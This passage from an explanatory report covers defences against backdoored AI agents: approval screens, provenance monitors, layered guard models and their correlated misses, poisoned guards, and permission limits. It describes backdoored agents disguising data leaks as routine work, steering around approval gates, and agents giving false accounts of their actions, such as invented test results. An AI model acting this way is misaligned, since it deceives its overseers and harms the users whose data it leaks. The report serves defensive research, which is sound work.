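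The results may overstate how well people judge actions with all four screens. Half of the proposed actions were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer at a real approval gate might see one harmful action in thousands, and the researchers expect habit to become the main danger then. Volunteers also took at least twice as long per decision with the two fuller screens as with the conventional one, and rated them considerably more demanding. An operator can't ask reviewers for that much attention hundreds of times a day, which is a better reason for limiting prompts to critical actions than any result in Yan's experiment.

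### Software that links the steps

The linked screen needs software that can trace where data came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records each tool call as it happens. When the agent writes a file, the monitor marks the file as possibly containing anything from the sources the agent used to make it, and attaches that history to every later copy. It then compares the proposed action with the user's instruction.

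In a separate test without volunteers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to decide on the other six. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. When harm depended on earlier steps, it detected 86% of harmful actions, but only 20% after the researchers removed its memory of those steps. Because the researchers changed only the monitor's memory, this is much stronger evidence for the value of context than the comparison of guards around Boisvert and colleagues' agents.

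The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this cut the number of runs with harm from 52 of 120 to six, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. No screen in the study helped people come close to that result. When software can establish that an action breaks the user's instruction, it should block the action without asking and leave people to judge only the cases it can't decide.

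A reviewer who relies on the monitor will inherit its mistakes. If the monitor misses a connection, the screen may present a harmful transfer as an ordinary one, and the reviewer could be more confident than with no summary. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice a wrong summary, but have not yet done so.

### Show the action, not the agent's account of it

An attacker who has trained an agent to leak data can also train it to describe the leak as a routine backup. A reviewer who reads only that description is relying on the attacker's account of the action.

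Agents without backdoors can also misreport what they have done. In Zhong and colleagues' reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11% of the cases where its reaction was known. In 68% of those cases, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

The approval screen should therefore show facts from the system that runs the tool. Hossain and colleagues' recorder does this and never uses the agent's own description of the action. It also ties each approval to the exact arguments shown, so an agent can't get approval for one transfer and then carry out another.

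In Boisvert and colleagues' shop example, the agent that leaks a customer's details might describe the call as "verifying the customer's record". A good approval screen would show the customer's request, which was only about her address, and the tool's name, the destination, and the fields being sent, including her payment details. It could also show that the shop has never sent data to that server before. The reviewer could then see that the action doesn't fit the request without knowing anything about backdoors.

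Exact arguments are of little use to a reviewer who can't read them. Zhang and Pei's agents encoded the user's profile before sending it, so a screen that printed the full request would have shown a long, meaningless string. The system should decode such strings where it can. Where it can't, it should state that the message contains data it can't read and list the records the agent opened beforehand. Readable text can also mislead. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware EviLLM* that several characters look almost identical to a semicolon, and that swapping one for another can disable a security check in a program. Software can highlight such characters far more reliably than a person can spot them.

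### People who did work with a backdoored model

In two older studies, programmers used a coding assistant whose model had a real backdoor, and they decided whether to keep the code it suggested.

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave 30 professional developers three short programming tasks. Ten used a backdoored assistant that wrote code from a description, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no assistant. The triggers were ordinary technical terms that a developer would use for the task. The payload was insecure code, such as a weak method of encrypting social security numbers.

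Developers using the code-writing assistant kept the planted flaws in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the flaw. Those using the completion tool kept them in 30% to 40% of cases, partly because many copied code from the web before the tool made a suggestion.

Nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote an insecure database query, so the backdoor made little difference on that task. It made a large difference for encryption, where eight of ten developers accepted the weak method from the code-writing assistant, while only one of the nine who completed the task without help chose it.

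Twelve of the 30 developers were security specialists, and they did not do clearly better than the others. Most developers checked whether the code ran, which it did. One specialist said he was too rushed to think about security.

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) reports a smaller test with ten programmers. The attackers had disguised the insecure code to get past automatic scanners. Nine programmers accepted at least one of the two planted flaws, and the tenth edited the code slightly but left a flaw in it. The programmers accepted the backdoored model's code about as often as a clean model's, but the comparison is weak because each model came with a different task.

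The models in these studies are far behind current ones, but the programmers' habits don't seem to have changed much. Ryu and colleagues tested 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, between November 2024 and May 2025. They tampered with ChatGPT through its account settings or a browser extension rather than backdooring the model. Seventeen participants submitted code with both planted flaws. Only two noticed anything strange, and neither realised it was an attack.

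Participants who said they had considered that the assistant's output might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws. The study had few participants and asked this question after the task, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers do better if they know an attack is possible, but an operator can tell them with very little effort.

Accepting code differs from approving a tool call because a developer can test the code before releasing it, whereas someone approving a payment can judge it only by what the screen shows. There appears to be no published experiment in which people approved or refused a backdoored agent's actions. The backdoored coding agents built for *Kerkoporta* (2026) ran only in isolated environments, away from real users.

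### When the payload looks like routine work

The planted code in these studies was hard to catch because it also did what the developer wanted. A backdoored agent can do the same. A command to delete the customer database stands out however the agent describes it, but when a customer really did ask for a refund, sending it to a new account looks like dozens of other refunds the reviewer has approved that week.

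Better screens help people catch such a payload only if they show a fact that distinguishes the payload from normal work. In the invoice example, that fact was the file's origin. For the refund, it could be that the customer's messages never mention the new account, or that the agent has sent three other refunds to it since Monday. The shop's software can look up and display both facts.

Sometimes nothing the reviewer sees would reveal the backdoor. If it makes the agent choose a slightly worse supplier whenever a certain product comes up, the request, the arguments and the history may all look normal. A careful reviewer would approve the purchase, just as they would if an honest agent had proposed it. More attention wouldn't help, but a spending cap or a list of suppliers chosen without the agent's advice would limit the loss.

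## How much protection do the layers give together?

Suppose one filter misses 20% of harmful replies and a second filter also misses 20%. If the second does as well on the replies that the first one missed as on any others, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule for layers that fail independently, where *m* is the share of attacks that each layer misses:

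share that gets through = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

If the two filters miss exactly the same replies, the second adds nothing and 20% still get through. Real layers usually fall between these cases, so an operator can't work out from the layers' separate scores what they will stop together.

### Llama Guard on both sides of a chatbot

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection is added by checking a model's replies as well as its prompts. They sent jailbreak prompts, requests written to get past a model's refusals, to ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model with weak safety training. Llama Guard 4 checked each prompt and then the reply. They kept only the prompts whose replies an automatic grader had judged harmful.

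Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of these prompts at the input. It then caught 13.7% of the replies to the prompts it had missed, or 5.6% of the whole set. Together, the two checks stopped 64.8% of the set (59.2% + 5.6%).

If the output check had caught 59.2% of the cases the input check missed, matching the input check's own rate, the two together would have caught 83.4%. That figure assumes the output check is as strong as the input check, but Chang and colleagues don't report how well the output check does on the replies to all the prompts. The assumption is reasonable because the same guard caught more in responses than in requests in *BELLS-O*, but the guard may be worse at judging this model's replies.

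Two other systems show the same pattern. OpenAI's moderation service missed 56.2% of the prompts, then caught 3.1% of the replies to the prompts it had missed. GuardrailAgent, the researchers' own system, missed 13.7% of the prompts and caught 15.9% of the replies to those. AutoDefense, which checks only replies, caught 47.3% of all the replies in the set, so many of the replies were recognisably harmful.

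Chang and colleagues also ran the guards on their full collection of jailbreak prompts, where Llama Guard 4's output check raised the total caught from 67.6% to 72.0%. This result is harder to interpret because the model may have refused some of the missed prompts or answered them harmlessly, leaving the output check nothing to catch.

The input check can't detect some backdoors because the messages that trigger them are innocent. If the counselling chatbot's backdoor is triggered when a client says she feels desperate, only the output check can protect her.

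### Rules overlap with models less than models do with each other

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between checks on agents' actions. The test set had 1,119 example actions, 560 of which a system should block. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. For the other checks, Yang asked four general-purpose models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to judge each action.

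| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an Anthropic model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Anthropic models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model missed almost exactly what multiplication predicts. The two models together missed nearly five times as much as it predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input:

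missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated, which leaves only the product. For the two Anthropic models, *ρ* is about 0.43. The product contributes 1.1 percentage points and the correlation adds about 4.1.

Yang turns such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent layers that would let through the same share:

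*n* = ln(share missed by all layers) ÷ ln(geometric mean of their separate miss rates)

For the two models, this is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of an independent layer. The result was between 1.2 and 1.6 for every pair of models, and between 1.8 and 2.1 for the rules paired with a model.

Using a second model from another company helped little. Yang added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the other models gave as much protection as 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

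Which layers were used mattered more than how many. Groups of three models let through between 19 and 32 of the 560 harmful actions. Adding the rules caught 17 to 28 of those, while adding a fourth model caught between none and 13. (These counts treat an action as missed if the check referred it to a person.) Yang also tried an extra pack of rules for cloud services. It cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but added nothing to any group of three models, because every group had already caught the actions that the pack newly caught.

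These results don't establish that rules and models fail independently. Yang found no correlation between their failures, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate one. On 558 risky shell commands that another team collected, the rules missed 77% and the models missed 60% to 73%, and they missed many of the same commands.

A layer can also be independent and still perform poorly. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a separate set from areas they did not cover well, such as cloud accounts and databases. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, and Yang points out that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action so that it fits none of their patterns.

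### More layers, more refusals

Adding filters also increases false alarms. If two independent filters each wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies, and either one can stop a reply, together they stop 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of harmless replies.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a much higher cost when they put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The safeguards included an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a filter for improbable text, two classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and a reminder to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the system with prompts that a search program had adapted to the safeguards.

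The guard model alone let 3% of attacks succeed, and all seven safeguards together let 2% succeed, a difference that could be due to chance. But all seven together refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts on similar topics, while the guard model alone refused 26. Together they refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused, probably because two of the safeguards change the model's input, which affects the later ones. They also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts.

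Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let 57% of attacks succeed, while the best of the six let 65% succeed by itself. The researchers would have expected 47% from the combination, based on which requests each safeguard failed to stop when tested alone. This difference is a reason for operators to test the whole system as well as its parts.

The guard model's own figure also depended on the attack. When another language model rewrote the prompts, 19% of the attacks succeeded against it.

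Layers can still be worth adding. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports that each of three defences caught some attacks that the other two missed, so the three together caught more than any one alone.

### A chain for a backdoored agent

The last layer around an agent is often a person, and Yang's data show how much can depend on that person's decisions. OpenAI's model referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions (8.4%) to human review. If every referral counts as caught, the model missed 1.4% of harmful actions, the best result of any check. If no referral counts, it missed 9.8%. If reviewers refused 60% of the harmful actions they saw, about 4.8% would get through (1.4% plus two fifths of 8.4%).

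The same kind of calculation gives a rough figure for a whole chain. Suppose a backdoored agent attempts a harmful action. A guard catches a share *g* of such actions, the approval gate covers a share *c* of the rest, and reviewers refuse a share *r* of what reaches them:

share stopped = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *c* × *r*

If *g* is 1%, *c* is 80% and *r* is 60%, the chain stops about 49% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.6). The guard contributes one percentage point of that, and the gate contributes the rest.

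The three inputs come from different settings, so the result is only an illustration. The guard's 1% is close to the share that Qwen3Guard flagged in one set of Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned training sessions. The 60% is roughly how often people refused overreaching actions under plain approval in Yan's experiment, where the agent had no backdoor. The 80% coverage is an assumption, since it depends on which actions the operator holds for approval.

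The next table changes these inputs. The alternative values for the guard and the reviewers come from other results for guards and approval screens.

| Change from the starting values | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Guard catches nothing | 48% |
| Guard catches 69% | 84% |
| Gate covers 50% | 31% |
| Gate covers everything | 60% |
| Reviewers refuse 33% | 27% |
| Reviewers refuse 76% | 61% |
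| Gate covers everything and reviewers refuse 76% | 76% |

At the starting values, raising the reviewers' refusal rate by ten percentage points adds about eight points to the share stopped. The same increase in coverage adds about six, and in the guard's catch rate about five. But the guard has by far the most room to improve. AprielGuard achieved the 69% in the table on poisoned sessions that still contained blatant hidden instructions, which an attacker can avoid leaving.

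Coverage also limits how much the layers can stop together. If the gate covers 80% of harmful actions, even perfect reviewers can't bring the total above about 80%, because the other 20% never reach them. An attacker who knows which actions need approval could train the agent to use only the ones that don't, in which case *c* is zero and the chain stops 1% of harmful actions.

The formula also assumes that reviewers do as well on the actions the guard missed as on any others. A data transfer that a guard classifies as routine probably looks routine to a person too, which would lower *r* for the actions that reach the gate.

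If the trigger appears repeatedly, protection depends heavily on what the operator does after the first refusal. If the chain stops each attempt independently with a probability of 49%, the chance that at least one of three gets through is about 89%. If the operator takes the agent offline the first time the chain stops something, about one harmful action gets through beforehand on average, compared with 99 for the guard alone. But a reviewer who refuses one odd request may take it for a mistake and leave the agent running.

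### Why layers miss the same things

Some harmful items are hard for every check to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 71% of the correlation between the safeguards other than the guard model disappeared when they allowed for how easily each request succeeded with no safeguard. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the extra shared misses among the models that judged actions, depending on how Yang measured it. An attacker who can choose the payload will look for one of these hard items.

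Shared origins are another cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions and found that two models often chose the same wrong answer. Models agreed more often when they had the same developer or architecture. On one benchmark, two large Llama models, one built from the other's text-only version, gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

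More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors. A stronger guard should still miss less overall, but an operator can't assume that its remaining misses are unrelated to those of another strong model.

Shared training data may explain why models from different companies fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about events. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. One possible reason, which the study suggests but did not test, is that all three companies train on much of the same public internet. Forecasting differs from judging harm, so these figures don't directly apply to guards.

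The same text can also mislead two layers. If a poisoned web page describes a transfer as a required compliance step, a guard that reads the page may approve the transfer, and so may a person who reads the agent's summary. Claude Code's classifier is less exposed because it doesn't read the agent's tool results.

Yang looked for one version of this effect by marking actions that disguised a command, for example by encoding it. Pairs of models were less likely to both miss these actions than plain actions of similar difficulty. This is weak evidence, because the narrower of the two categories contained at most three shared misses for any pair. Also, nobody had written the actions to fool the models.

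### A guard that is poisoned or damaged

The guard can have a backdoor too. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data of a small guard based on Llama. The guard already labelled 45.0% of unsafe prompts as safe before poisoning, and this rose to 82.9% afterwards when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary material was 92.7% both before and after, so a standard test would not have revealed the change.

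The same attacker could also tamper with both the model and its guard. Tong and colleagues tested something close to this by backdooring a chatbot and a second model that graded its replies from 1 to 5. The chatbot put the grader's trigger in every reply, so one layer's failure caused the other's. The grader had never given these replies the top mark before it was poisoned, but it did so 94% of the time afterwards.

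That attacker controlled the grader's whole training set. An attacker who could only plant text for the developer to collect, and could not choose its marks, got the top mark about 1% of the time. Tong and colleagues also removed the stronger backdoor by averaging the weights of two graders trained for related tasks, even though both were poisoned. They did not try this on the guard.

A guard can also fail without an attacker. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards before and after retraining them on 2,000 harmless examples of a model following instructions. A 2-billion-weight version of Granite Guardian rejected 85% of harmful prompts before the retraining and none after it, when its output was neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. WildGuard's rejection rate fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's internal separation of harmful from harmless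 text weakened but did not disappear.

The test used only 20 harmful prompts and looked for keywords in the output. The training examples had no safety labels, so the retraining may have taught the guards to stop giving verdicts. An operator adapting a guard to a particular business would be more likely to train it on labelled examples, which might do less damage.

If the system had blocked everything not clearly labeled "safe", Granite Guardian's failure would have caused visible blocking instead of letting unchecked content through. Rerunning a fixed set of harmful examples after every update would also reveal this kind of damage, but not a backdoor in the guard, because the examples wouldn't contain the trigger.

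### Limits that don't have to recognise harm

An operator can also restrict what the agent can do. This restriction stops every payload that needs a forbidden action, however innocent it looks, but has no effect on other payloads.

If a backdoor makes the shop agent issue 100 wrongful refunds of £40 in one day, a guard with a 1% catch rate stops one and the shop loses £3,960. The £500 daily cap on refunds stops the agent after 12, at a loss of £480, although on a busy day it would also delay legitimate refunds until somebody approved them.

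**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the tools, data and permissions its work needs. If the shop agent has no tool for deleting the customer database, no trigger can make it delete the database through its tools. The operator has to work out what the agent needs and update the permissions when its job changes, and the agent will fail at legitimate tasks that nobody foresaw. Least privilege also can't stop the agent from misusing a permission it needs, such as issuing refunds.

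**A list of permitted destinations** restricts where the agent can send data. It would have blocked the leaks in Boisvert and colleagues' shop, and it works just as well on encoded data, because the system checks only the address. Zhang and Pei recommend such lists, along with caps on how much each tool can send.

The attacker's server in the study posed as an ordinary search or documentation service. An operator who was fooled and added it to the list of permitted services would let the leak through. A permitted service can also leak stolen data, for example if the agent may post on a public forum. The list would barely restrict an agent that answers shop email, but it would severely limit one whose job is to research unfamiliar websites.

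**Separating the tools that read private data from those that send data** gives protection even when the destination is on the list. Zhang and Pei recommend requiring explicit permission before a single agent run can both read a user's stored details and contact an outside server. They did not test any of these limits.

The shop could do this by splitting its agent into one part that opens customer records but can't send anything, and another that writes to customers but can't open records. Ordinary code passes only a few fixed fields between them, such as an order number and a delivery date, and checks that each has the expected form. If the first part could pass free text, a backdoored model could hide a customer's address in it. Replies become less flexible, because the developer has to decide in advance which facts a reply may contain. Splitting the agent also wouldn't prevent wrongful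 refunds.

Several research systems enforce limits like these in code. As Yang describes them, Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and with what arguments, FIDES tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules to it, and CaMeL checks permissions before each tool call. Yang found no measurement in this work of whether different checks fail on the same cases.

**A sandbox** is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without access to the rest of the computer. If the sandbox has no network connection, a triggered agent can't send anything out while it works there. Any files it destroys are copies. Sandboxing requires extra computing, and without a network connection the agent can't do tasks such as installing software from the internet or paying a supplier.

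The sandbox also gives no protection against results that leave it. When Wu and colleagues' Caper checked each command's effects before keeping them, 8% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. If the payload is a security flaw in a program, the flaw leaves the sandbox with the finished code, and someone has to find it by reading or testing that code.

Few studies have measured how well any of these limits work around a backdoored agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with attacks through what the agent reads, and only 4.7% with weaknesses in how it acts, such as tool misuse and sandbox escapes. Deep and colleagues came closest to a direct test with a fixed filter that let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, but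 the model behind it had no backdoor. An operator can still test a limit without a backdoored model by sending the forbidden tool call directly and checking that the system refuses it.
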